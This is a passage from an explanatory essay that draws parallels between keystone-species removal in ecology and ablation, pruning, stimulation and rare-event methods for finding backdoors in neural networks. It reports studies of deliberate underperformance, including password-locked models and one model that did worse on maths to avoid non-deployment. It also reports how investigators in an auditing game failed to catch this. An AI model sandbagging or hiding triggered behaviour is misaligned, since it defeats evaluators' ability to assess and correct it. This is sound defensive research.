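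The choice of replacement value can also reverse the conclusion about a component. Ahmad and colleagues point out that ablation may do more than remove a signal. Suppose that a neuron's output is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Replacing it with 5 removes the distinction, but replacing it with zero sends later layers a signal for "false" five times stronger than normal, because zero is five units below the midpoint and 4 is only one. Zeroing the neuron would therefore push the model towards the wrong answer on true statements, making the neuron look vital, and towards the right answer on false ones, making it look harmful.

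Mean ablation has the opposite weakness. As *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes, it leaves the component's average output in place, so it can't reveal the importance of anything constant. A search for a backdoor could therefore miss the most important component if the researcher averages over the wrong prompts. Suppose a component outputs 8 whenever the trigger is present and zero otherwise. If the researcher averages over triggered prompts, the replacement value is also 8, and the ablation changes nothing. Resampling from other triggered prompts fails in the same way. Replacing the output with the average over ordinary text, which is almost zero, would remove the signal and expose the dependence. This example follows from the definitions, not from an experiment.

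Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least average damage on a chosen set of text. It therefore does no more average damage on that text than zero or mean ablation, so it should exaggerate the component's importance less. But if the text consists only of triggered prompts and damage is measured as loss of the triggered behaviour, the optimal constant in the example is again 8. Whichever method they use, researchers looking for a trigger should therefore take replacement values from matched prompts that lack the trigger. They should also make replacements of similar size in other components, for the same reason that Lyons and Schwartz removed an equal weight of common plants.

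### Neurons that rescale the output

Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the final running sum by a measure of the sum's size. This step, called normalisation, lets a neuron change every logit without favouring any particular token. Researchers have found neurons of this general kind, which they call entropy neurons, that reduce a model's confidence.

Suppose that the rest of the running sum has size 4, and a neuron adds a pattern of size 3 at right angles to it that has no direct effect on any token's logit. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total size is 5. Without the neuron, the model divides the sum by 4 instead of 5, so every logit grows by 25 per cent. If the two leading tokens have logits of 10 and 8, the gap between them grows from 2 to 2.5, and the odds of the first over the second rise from about 7 to 1 to about 12 to 1. A search based on direct effects would miss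 this neuron. A researcher who fully ablated it would see the change in confidence unless they recorded only the model's first choice, which stays the same.

Normalisation can also disguise what an ordinary head does. For a head whose output goes straight to the final sum, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Here S is the size the model divides by before the ablation, and S′ is the size afterwards. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 20, of which a head contributes 0.5. If ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.01, the logit falls by about 0.3 and the head looks helpful. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.5 and the head looks harmful. Rushing and Nanda saw such reversals when they zeroed a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, where only the normalisation could change in response.

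Estimates of how much normalisation contributes to self-repair differ widely. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to it. The difference may arise because Ahmad's team swapped in values from matched statements, which doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum. Gong and colleagues found that holding the normalisation fixed raised their success rate at identifying backup heads from 94 to 98 per cent. But fixing it would also hide the main effect of an entropy neuron. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of component is involved can run the ablation with and without fixing the normalisation and compare the results.

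## Why does a removal show nothing under the wrong conditions?

The starfish species that Paine removed at Mukkaw Bay does not control mussels everywhere it lives. In Menge's 1994 study in Oregon, it kept mussels in check on headlands exposed to waves but had a weak effect or none in sheltered places. Power and colleagues note that the two kinds of site were sometimes only tens of metres apart. Few young mussels arrived at the sheltered sites, and at one of them shifting sand sometimes buried and killed the mussels on the lower shore, so the starfish had little to control.

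The effect of removing a species can depend as much on when it is removed as on where. In some Californian rivers, young steelhead and a species of minnow control how much algae grows, but only after winter floods have scoured the riverbed. The floods kill grazing animals that the fish cannot easily eat. In drought years these grazers survive, and an ecologist who removed the fish then would probably see little change in the algae. Similarly, the effect of sea urchins on kelp forests depends on their food supply. Where loose kelp is plentiful, the urchins eat that and leave the living plants alone, but where it is scarce they can strip a forest bare. Even the kangaroo rats of Portal may hold back grassland only because the site is close to the natural boundary between shrubland and grassland.

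Power and colleagues therefore conclude that a field guide to strongly interacting species would need maps of how each species' impact varies with disturbance, productivity and the other species present. Terry and colleagues add that a single average of one species' effect on another discards this information. Averaging the effect of a rarely active component of a neural network discards nearly all the information about how that effect varies.

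### When a component outputs zero

Some context dependence in networks resembles that in ecosystems. Adaptation, for example, ended one Qwen version's reliance on its super experts. A dormant component is a more extreme case. If its output is zero at every token of an input, replacing that output with zero changes nothing. Its average impact is therefore p × d, as in the calculation of community importance, where p is here the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger and d is the average impact when the trigger is present. The formula is exact for an expert that the router doesn't pick. It is only approximate for mean ablation, which adds a tiny constant everywhere, and for neurons in many language models, which give small non-zero outputs even when nominally off.

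Suppose ablating one component raises the loss by 5, but only on the one input in a million that contains its trigger. The average rise is then 0.000005. If ablating a second component raises the loss by 0.001 on every input, its average effect is 200 times larger, even though ablating the first raises the loss 5,000 times as much when the trigger is present.

### How many inputs a search needs

The chance that n random inputs all lack the trigger is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger at least once, this must fall to 0.05, so pn must be about 3. A researcher therefore needs about 3/p inputs. For a trigger that appears in one input in a million, the figures are:

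| Random inputs | Chance of meeting the trigger at least once |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

Three million inputs is a modest number for a small model. The researcher also doesn't have to rerun all of them for every component. Ablating a component can matter only on inputs where it was active, and the researcher can identify those from a recording of the intact network.

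A planted trigger could be far rarer. If it consists of three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random three-token string matches it once in 125 trillion attempts on average, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it would take about 375 trillion attempts. Ordinary text is not random, so it may contain the phrase much more often, or never.

### Averages, percentiles and maxima

The intact and ablated networks can process identical inputs, so comparing their next-token probabilities involves no sampling noise, unlike comparing two stretches of shore. Rounding errors remain, but they would not hide a rise of 5 in the loss.

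If three million inputs include three with the trigger, the paired differences are 2,999,997 zeros and three values of about 5. The maximum is about 5, but the average is about 0.000005, which is easy to overlook in a ranking of components. Other statistics that describe the tail of the distribution may also miss the effect. The 99.9th percentile is zero, because far fewer than one input in 1,000 contains the trigger. The average of the 3,000 largest differences is about 0.005, a thousandth of the damage on an input with the trigger.

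The maximum tends to rise as the sample grows, and removing an ordinary component may also do severe damage on one odd input. A large maximum is therefore a reason to examine a component, but it doesn't prove that a behaviour depends on it. If the sample doesn't contain the trigger, the maximum is zero too.

### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers have developed ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output without waiting for it to appear in random samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods against known frequencies. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens or of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each kind to measure how often it predicted each token. They then picked tokens that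 the model predicted between once in 100,000 texts and once in a billion, and tried to estimate those frequencies with only about 65,000 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for texts that make the rare output likely and samples them more often. It then reduces their weight to compensate, so a text made 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth each time it appears. The other approach, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any text that produces the output. Its more successful version records the model's final internal state on each of 65,000 texts and splits each state into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the proportion that would produce the target token.

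Importance sampling did better than extrapolation. On the four-layer model, its stronger version had an average error score of 1.48, where zero is perfect, compared with 2.16 for extrapolation and 2.62 for giving the same best guess for every token. A single estimate would score 1.48 if it were nearly four times too low or about eleven times too high. These scores overstate how well all the methods work, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies, which nobody would know in a real search.

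Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and texts without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no text that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Their method starts with internal states drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each stage, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

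This method was less biased than extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu found that the better choice depends on whether underestimates do more harm than overestimates, as they might in a safety audit. They also warn that some of the states their method reaches may be ones that no text could produce.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

A model that samples its words at random can also give a rare answer to an ordinary prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it generated 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

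They estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers and correcting for the steering. They also found that rephrasing one request, with no attempt to trick the model, raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Testing a single wording can therefore be as misleading as testing starfish in a single cove.

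Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. One group of events concerned whether particular tokens appeared. For the rarest of these, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with retraining included. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 95 per cent of repeated runs typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

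An error of that size matters if a researcher measures a component's impact by estimating a behaviour's probability before and after ablation, because it would hide even a component that doubled the probability. It would be better to keep any prompt or answer the search found and compare the prompt's effect, or the answer's probability, in the intact and ablated networks, since a paired comparison avoids the estimation error. None of these teams tested this use of their methods.

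Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst result among many prompts from a much smaller set. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model would show some behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fitted a line that relates a prompt's rarity to its score:

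score = −log(−log(probability))

Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a larger set. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 100 million attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The tenfold increase in prompts has halved the logarithm of the probability, so the method would predict one success in 100 attempts for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in ten for the worst of 100,000.

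In tests on misuse of Claude models, these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The larger sets had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the smaller ones. Jones and colleagues assume that both sets came from the same source, and warn that the smaller one may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

### Triggers unlike anything in the sample

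A backdoor could break that last assumption. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw 98 per cent of the time when a secret phrase is present and almost never otherwise. The ten riskiest prompts in a sample without the phrase might differ only in how often the model makes ordinary mistakes, so a line fitted to them would not predict the jump to 98 per cent. Similarly, even a perfect estimate of how often the model gives a rare answer to a fixed prompt without the phrase would not reveal what it does when the phrase is there.

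Importance sampling can in principle find a trigger, but it needs a signal that shows whether the search is getting closer. Yang and colleagues point out that if this signal misses some of the ways an event can happen, the rest of the method cannot recover them. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256. This function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. An input search would also fail to find a backdoor that opened only when the SHA-256 value of a prompt matched a stored number.

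Extrapolating from internal states avoids the search but works poorly when a behaviour depends on one component. Wu and Hilton show that if a state is split into two parts that contribute equally to an output of probability p, recombining the parts requires only about 1/√p samples, or 10,000 for an output that occurs once in 100 million texts. If one part alone determines the output, recombining doesn't help, and the method needs about 1/p samples, or 100 million. A dormant component could easily fall into the second case, because recombining recorded states cannot activate a component that was inactive in all of them.

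Wu and Hilton suggest sampling from a distribution so wide that every possible input could appear. That would include the trigger, but any particular phrase would be extremely rare. The three-token phrase above would be 125,000 times rarer than the rarest events in their tests.

Another approach is to analyze the weights, which include a dormant component even when no input activates it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the activations' averages, how they vary together, and sometimes finer details of their distribution. In some tests this was over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became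 rarer. But they tested it mainly on simple networks with random weights and random numerical inputs, and their proof covers average performance over random weights. Random weights lack the structure that training or a planted backdoor gives a network.

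## Can trigger-conditioned behaviour be found through inactive components?

Researchers who don't know a trigger can still list the components that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and that list may include the ones that respond to the trigger. In 2018 a team of security researchers deleted the least active neurons, which they identified without using the triggers, from three networks with planted backdoors. The backdoors vanished or became much weaker. Later tests found networks in which deleting such neurons did little or nothing to weaken the backdoor. Other researchers have tried switching these neurons on instead.

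### Deleting the quiet neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and receives one with a backdoor. The customer has clean test data but doesn't know the trigger. Gu and colleagues had already found that inputs with a trigger activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs. Neurons in these networks output either zero or a positive number, so a dormant neuron is one that outputs zero.

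The team planted three backdoors. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a speech network report each spoken digit as the next one up. A sticky note on a traffic sign made a detector mistake the sign for another type. The defence, fine-pruning, has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in one late layer.
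2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on clean inputs again.
3. Continue with the next quietest neuron until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, which was about 4 per cent in the tests.
4. Train what remains briefly on clean inputs (fine-tuning) to recover the lost accuracy.

The deletions go through three phases. The first neurons deleted are active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. The next ones respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and deleting them disables the backdoor while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the procedure reaches neurons used for clean inputs, accuracy drops, and the deletions stop. The defender can see only the drop in accuracy, because measuring the backdoor's success requires the trigger.

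| Backdoor | Success with no defence | After deletion only | After fine-tuning only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic sign | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Using both steps lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign backdoor probably looks more resistant than it was, because any wrong answer on a sign with a sticky note counted as a successful attack.

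Fine-tuning alone did poorly on two of the three backdoors. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg explain that training adjusts a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates it, so a neuron that is dormant on all clean inputs keeps its weights. This doesn't explain the face backdoor, which fine-tuning alone removed completely. Perhaps its neurons were slightly active on clean faces, or changes elsewhere in the network disrupted it.

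The method is a crude way to find components. The backdoors collapsed only after the team had deleted 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons, so a defender would have a safer network but little idea which of the deleted neurons had mattered.

### Backdoors without dormant neurons

The same paper showed that a backdoor can share neurons with the network's normal task, in which case deleting the least active neurons doesn't remove it. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem unintentionally in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained a network to classify internet connections as attacks or harmless traffic, with a backdoor that made it classify certain attacks as harmless. In separate tests, they then deleted the least active neurons from all five layers, from only the first layer, and from only the last.

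None of these deletions removed the backdoor, and removing too many neurons damaged ordinary accuracy. The result was the same when the team ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly. They then checked how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with the presence of the trigger. If separate neurons had handled the backdoor, each correlation would have been close to one or zero, but many were in between. Bachl and colleagues concluded that most neurons were used for both the backdoor and regular traffic. Fine-tuning didn't help much either, and took more computation than training a new network.

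Deletion did work on a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The team deleted the leaves that clean inputs used least. On one dataset, the backdoor's success fell almost to zero, and accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99 per cent even with 90 per cent of the leaves gone. On another, about 30 per cent of the backdoor's success remained, which the team attributes to some ordinary traffic resembling the triggered traffic.

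The contrast suggests that the 2018 assumption is safe when the architecture sends each input to only some components. An input reaches only one leaf in each tree, so a leaf that no clean input reaches can't affect the answers on clean inputs. An expert that the router never picks is similar, but pruning experts by frequency also removes some that the router picks for a few vital tokens. In an ordinary layer, every neuron receives every input, and nothing in the architecture makes different neurons handle different inputs.

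*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, July 2026) reports another failure in spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and emit a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The trigger was a change in the timing of events in a recording. The researchers deleted the neurons that fired least on clean recordings, stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. In three of six combinations of dataset and architecture, the backdoor's success didn't change. In the others, it fell by 0.12, 0.25 and 0.28 on a scale from zero to one.

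Even these falls are doubtful. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the standard errors of the two largest falls are 0.14 and 0.27, so a single run could account for much of the effect. The team also left out the fine-tuning step, so they tested only half of the 2018 method. They argue that the network learned the trigger with neurons that ordinary recordings already used, so no dormant neuron formed. That fits the result, but unlike Bachl's team, they don't report measuring the overlap.

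Some triggers exist without anyone having planted them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models trained normally on clean data and found 315 triggers. One was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made an image classifier give the same wrong answer on 94 per cent of 50,000 test pictures. In a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90 per cent of reviews. The count depends on a broad definition of a trigger, since it includes those that blend half of another picture into the image, which would cause errors in almost any classifier.

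Fine-pruning hardly helped against these triggers. Patches succeeded as often in the pruned models as in the originals, and triggers that change an image's general style usually succeeded only slightly less often. The team searched for new triggers in each pruned model, so the result shows that pruned models still have triggers, but not that each original trigger survived. They attribute most of the problem to the training data. Triggers built using three models also worked on models with different architectures, usually more than 70 per cent of the time, presumably because all the models had learned the same superficial patterns from the same pictures.

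A search for neurons that rarely fire would miss those that handle both a trigger and everyday inputs, because the everyday inputs keep them active. It would miss the Colorado neuron, which has a rare second role, for the same reason.

### Switching a neuron on

Ecologists can't learn what a species does by removing it from a place where it is already absent, but they might learn by adding it. Similarly, zeroing a dormant neuron changes nothing, but forcing it to a high value may produce the behaviour without the trigger.

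Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, built a backdoor scanner on this idea and named it Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the practice of applying electric current to brain cells to learn what they do. It needs one clean image for each class that the network can recognise. The scanner runs an image through the network, holds every other neuron in the layer at its observed value, and varies one neuron's activation while recording the score of each class. It repeats this for the other images and for every neuron, then calculates:

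lift for a class = smallest rise in its score across images of other classes, with the neuron at its most effective value

suspicion = largest lift − second-largest lift

Taking the smallest rise makes sense because a planted trigger should work on any picture. The subtraction lowers the suspicion of neurons for ordinary features that several classes share. A neuron that lifts "airplane" by 12 and "bird" by 11 gets a suspicion of 1. One that lifts "airplane" by 9 and nothing else by more than 2 gets a suspicion of 7 and is the better candidate.

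Even a highly suspicious neuron may never reach the necessary value on any real input. Similarly, releasing a predator on an island it could never have reached would have large effects that explain little about the island as it was. The scanner therefore tries to reconstruct a trigger for each of the ten most suspicious neurons. It searches for a small pattern that raises the neuron's activation while leaving the rest of its layer almost unchanged, then stamps the pattern on other clean images and counts how many switch to the suspected class.

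The team tested 177 networks with planted backdoors and 144 clean ones. The reconstructed patterns switched 77 to 100 per cent of images in every group of backdoored networks. Clean networks usually gave much lower figures, but the highest was 80 per cent, above the lowest figure for a backdoored group. The two kinds of network could still be told apart within each dataset, since the clean network for the dataset with the 77 per cent figure scored only 5 per cent, but no single cut-off works for all the datasets.

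The clean networks with high scores had learned unusually strong ordinary features. In two examples the reconstructed pattern resembled a deer's antlers, and stamping it on pictures of other things made the network classify them as deer. Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 downloaded networks whose history they didn't know. In one that estimates age, a pattern made the network classify 88 per cent of test images as aged 25 to 32, while the highest figure among its 14 peers was 57 per cent. A network that classifies gender reached 86 per cent, but a peer reached 83. Nobody knows whether either network had a planted backdoor. Tao and colleagues later found triggers in clean models, so such results can occur without one.

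The scanner made plainer errors when *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) adapted it to spiking networks. It flagged a clean network as compromised and identified the wrong target class in a backdoored one. Reconstruction also finds only triggers that its search can represent. Riaño and colleagues ran a different scanner, which searched for a fixed visual pattern, on their three convolutional networks, where the trigger depended on timing. It never identified the target class. A version that searched over time recovered a burst of events in all three networks.

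The main assumption behind ABS is that one neuron is enough to produce the target answer. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls this assumption critical and adds that the scanner can handle only one trigger per class. The single-neuron assumption held in the networks that Liu and Lee's team studied. They usually found several compromised neurons in each, averaging two to eight depending on the network and dataset, and any one of them led to a working trigger.

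Removing one of several such neurons may therefore do nothing, as in the earlier example of two components that both detect a trigger, but switching one on works. When a behaviour needs two neurons at once, the results reverse:

| How neurons A and B produce the behaviour | Remove A, with the trigger present | Switch A on, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Behaviour continues | Behaviour appears |
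| Both are needed | Behaviour stops | Nothing happens |

The table is based on reasoning about the two cases, not on an experiment, and real neurons will often fall between them. Still, each test covers the case that the other misses. Only stimulation can be run without the trigger, so a researcher without the trigger can only get the results in the second column and will miss behaviour that needs a group of neurons. Stimulating groups would help, but as with removing groups, there are too many combinations to test them all.

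### Noise that restores withheld abilities

Some triggers suppress the unwanted behaviour instead of causing it. A password-locked model, for example, does badly on certain questions unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers build such models to study sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. An evaluator who doesn't use the password sees the poor performance on those questions but has no good performance to compare it with.

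Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, looked for that performance by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model it may damage whatever holds the performance down before it damages the ability itself, and then scores rise. The team tried 100 noise levels with five random seeds and calculated

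improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

| Model and test | How the researchers induced poor performance | Ratio when trying | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction to answer wrongly | 1.03 | 10.29 |
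| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction to answer wrongly | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Incentive to do badly | 1.08 | 1.52 |

In the last row, the model read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths, but it was not told to fail. It then got 20 of 30 problems right. Two noisy copies got all 30 right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

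The ratio uses the best of about 500 noisy copies, so chance alone raises it slightly above 1. The highest ratio for a model that was trying was 1.14, only slightly below the 1.18 for Llama-3-8B. On models it had not seen, a classifier trained on these ratios was 96 per cent accurate at telling models that were trying from those that were not.

Random guessing can also help explain very large ratios. A ratio of 10.29 is possible only if the accuracy without noise was below 10 per cent, and guessing among four answers would score about 25 per cent. If the noise only stopped Phi-3-medium from following the instruction to answer wrongly, and left it guessing, the ratio would still be above 2.5. Guessing can't explain the gains on school maths, where the model has to work out a number.

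Noise injection detects suppression but doesn't locate it, because it disturbs weights throughout the network. It also works only if the suppression is more fragile than the ability being suppressed. Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may rely on abilities that noise destroys just as quickly. The method also doesn't reveal an ordinary backdoor, because a model with one already performs as well as it can on prompts that lack the trigger.

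### An auditing game with locked language models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could pick out locked models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, both versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A second team had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

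The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something from a model's internal state, in this case whether the model is being deceptive. The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

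The probes did better than the transcripts. On one sandbagging model, they correctly indicated deception in many tests. But they also gave false alarms on harmless models, such as one that habitually used double negatives, and the investigators found the results hard to calibrate and trust. Probes read the internal state as a whole, so even a correct alarm doesn't show which components are responsible.

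In a second phase the investigators had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Demonstrations from tests on which a model was not sandbagging didn't stop the sandbagging elsewhere. But training on a correct demonstration sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

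Both training results fit the explanation from *Fine-Pruning* that training changes only what its inputs activate. A test question without the password activates the components behind the locked behaviour, so training on one correct answer can change them. A demonstration from another test may never activate them. If nobody knows a backdoor's trigger, every available demonstration may likewise fail to activate the backdoor's components. This link between the two studies is an inference, since Taylor and colleagues trained whole models and didn't track individual components.

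After the game, the two teams together tried noise injection and features from sparse autoencoders on the same models. Both methods looked promising, but by then the teams knew which models were sandbagging, and they found no strong evidence that either method would have changed the result.

These experiments don't show whether a planted trigger in a language model depends on a few components or many. Noise and training both change many weights at once, and probes read many components together. All three methods could therefore give the same results whether the trigger depended on a dozen neurons or was spread over a whole layer.

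### Planted and unplanned triggers

Planted triggers are useful because the researcher knows the right answer. In the auditing game, a model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some test by at least ten percentage points and the difference was statistically significant on 100 questions. The password could not contain any hint. Researchers could therefore count both false alarms and misses, which nobody can do with the 30 networks downloaded for ABS.

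However, a planted behaviour may not resemble one that arises unplanned. Taylor and colleagues warn that training may unlock a password-locked model more easily than a model that sandbags because of goals it has acquired. They also see reasons why the real case could be easier. One is that a model that reasons about its strategy may reveal it in writing, whereas their sandbagging models had learned the behaviour directly and didn't need to reason about it.

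Image classifiers provide some discouraging evidence on the direction of this error. Existing scanners that had performed well on planted backdoors found at most 65 triggers in the 56 normally trained models, and ABS found 53, while Tao and colleagues found 315 with their own methods. Part of the gap arises because the older scanners found only patches, whereas the 315 also included changes to colour, style and reflections.

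False alarms may be the larger problem in language models. The same team ran two trigger-reconstruction methods on 14 normally trained models that classify film reviews or news articles. In every model they found a phrase of at most ten words that changed more than 80 per cent of the answers. Each phrase is a real weakness that an attacker could use, but none is evidence that somebody planted a backdoor.

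## Can critical components be found without removing each one?

Removing every species in turn is impractical in most communities, so ecologists have tried to predict which removals would matter from species' traits, experiments on a few species, and records of which species live together. Neural network researchers can work faster, using one backward calculation through a network to estimate the effect of removing each component. But almost all these methods need data in which the species varies or the component is active.

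### Traits and path analysis

Power and colleagues point out that Paine's starfish and the sea otters of kelp forests share two traits. Both eat a lot relative to how fast their prey multiplies, and both concentrate on a species that could otherwise take over or strip the habitat. A preference for the dominant prey does not reliably identify a keystone, however. When Menge's team surveyed well-studied marine and freshwater communities, they found predators with this preference in places both with and without keystone predation. Output size is similarly unreliable as a sign of a critical component in neural networks, since the two experts with extreme outputs in gpt-oss-20b were dispensable.

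Path analysis requires removing only one or two species. Wootton (1994), in *Predicting Direct and Indirect Effects*, used cages to keep birds off patches of rocky shore. Goose barnacles increased, while acorn barnacles, mussels and predatory whelks declined. The comparison did not show why whelks declined without birds.

To find out, the ecologist draws a diagram of plausible causal links and uses regression to estimate the strength of each link from how the species vary together across plots. Multiplying the strengths along a path gives that path's effect, and adding the paths gives the net effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that birds affect goose barnacles by −0.5, goose barnacles affect acorn barnacles by −0.6, and acorn barnacles, which whelks eat, affect whelks by +0.7. Whelks also eat goose barnacles, which affect them by +0.2. The effect of birds on whelks is then

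(−0.5 × −0.6 × 0.7) + (−0.5 × 0.2) = 0.21 − 0.10 = +0.11

Birds help the whelks by eating goose barnacles, which leaves space for the acorn barnacles. Wootton manipulated birds, whelks and both kinds of barnacle separately to test 11 of the interactions his path analysis predicted. The experiments supported all 11.

In a later interview, *Revisiting Wootton 1994* (Sridhar, 2020), Wootton said that path analysis has trouble when two species affect each other, as predators and prey do. It can also miss a species whose numbers barely change. Bird numbers vary little naturally, so the analysis would probably have missed their effect if he had not experimentally excluded them. He added that in his then-unpublished work, species with widespread effects in experiments tended to be abundant, well connected and relatively steady in number. If so, path analysis may miss some of the most influential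 species unless someone disturbs them. A neural network component that outputs zero throughout a sample is the extreme case, because its output doesn't vary at all.

### Indices from models and surveys

Researchers can also remove species from a computer model of the community. *Deciphering microbial interactions and detecting keystone species with co-occurrence networks* (2014) describes setting each species' abundance to zero, simulating the community until it settles, and counting the species lost. The result depends on the model's accuracy. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* (2024) explains that microbiologists often pick candidate keystones by their position in a network of species, then test them by deleting them from that network. This can show that a candidate keeps the network connected, but it doesn't show that the living community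 depends on that species.

Network position may be a poor guide to a species' importance, even in simulations. Borrelli and Wu (2017), in *Defining and predicting keystone species in the tangled bank*, removed every species in turn from model communities. Species with more links had larger impacts when all interactions were predation, but not when the communities also included other kinds. Statistical models predicted a species' impact poorly from the ways it interacted with others.

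Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying keystone species in microbial communities using deep learning*, avoided drawing a network of interactions. They trained a neural network to predict the proportions of species in a microbial community from a list of the species present. They then deleted one species from the list and asked for a new prediction:

keystoneness = impact × (1 − p)

Here p is the species' share of the community. The impact is the distance between the proportions predicted after the species is removed and those expected if the remaining species kept their existing ratio. Suppose a community is 50 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 20 per cent C. If removing C did not change the ratio of A to B, they would make up 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. If the network predicts 90 and 10 per cent instead, 27.5 per cent of the community has shifted from B to A. The impact is 0.275, and C's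 keystoneness is 0.275 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.22.

For a species with a share of one in a million, community importance multiplies the impact by a million, while this index multiplies it by 0.999999. The index therefore doesn't magnify measurement errors for rare species, but it also gives almost the same weight to a species with a 1 per cent share as to one with a share of one in a million. It would rank rarely active components almost entirely by total impact.

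The team tested their predictions on real communities assembled from eight soil bacteria. Their method correctly identified the species with the highest keystoneness in 85 per cent of the communities. Choosing the species with the most links in a correlation network was right in 40 per cent, and choosing the one that most often lay on the shortest routes between others was right in 25 per cent. This is a strong result for a small set of species, but the method learns from communities with different combinations of species, so it would have no basis for judging a species absent from every sample.

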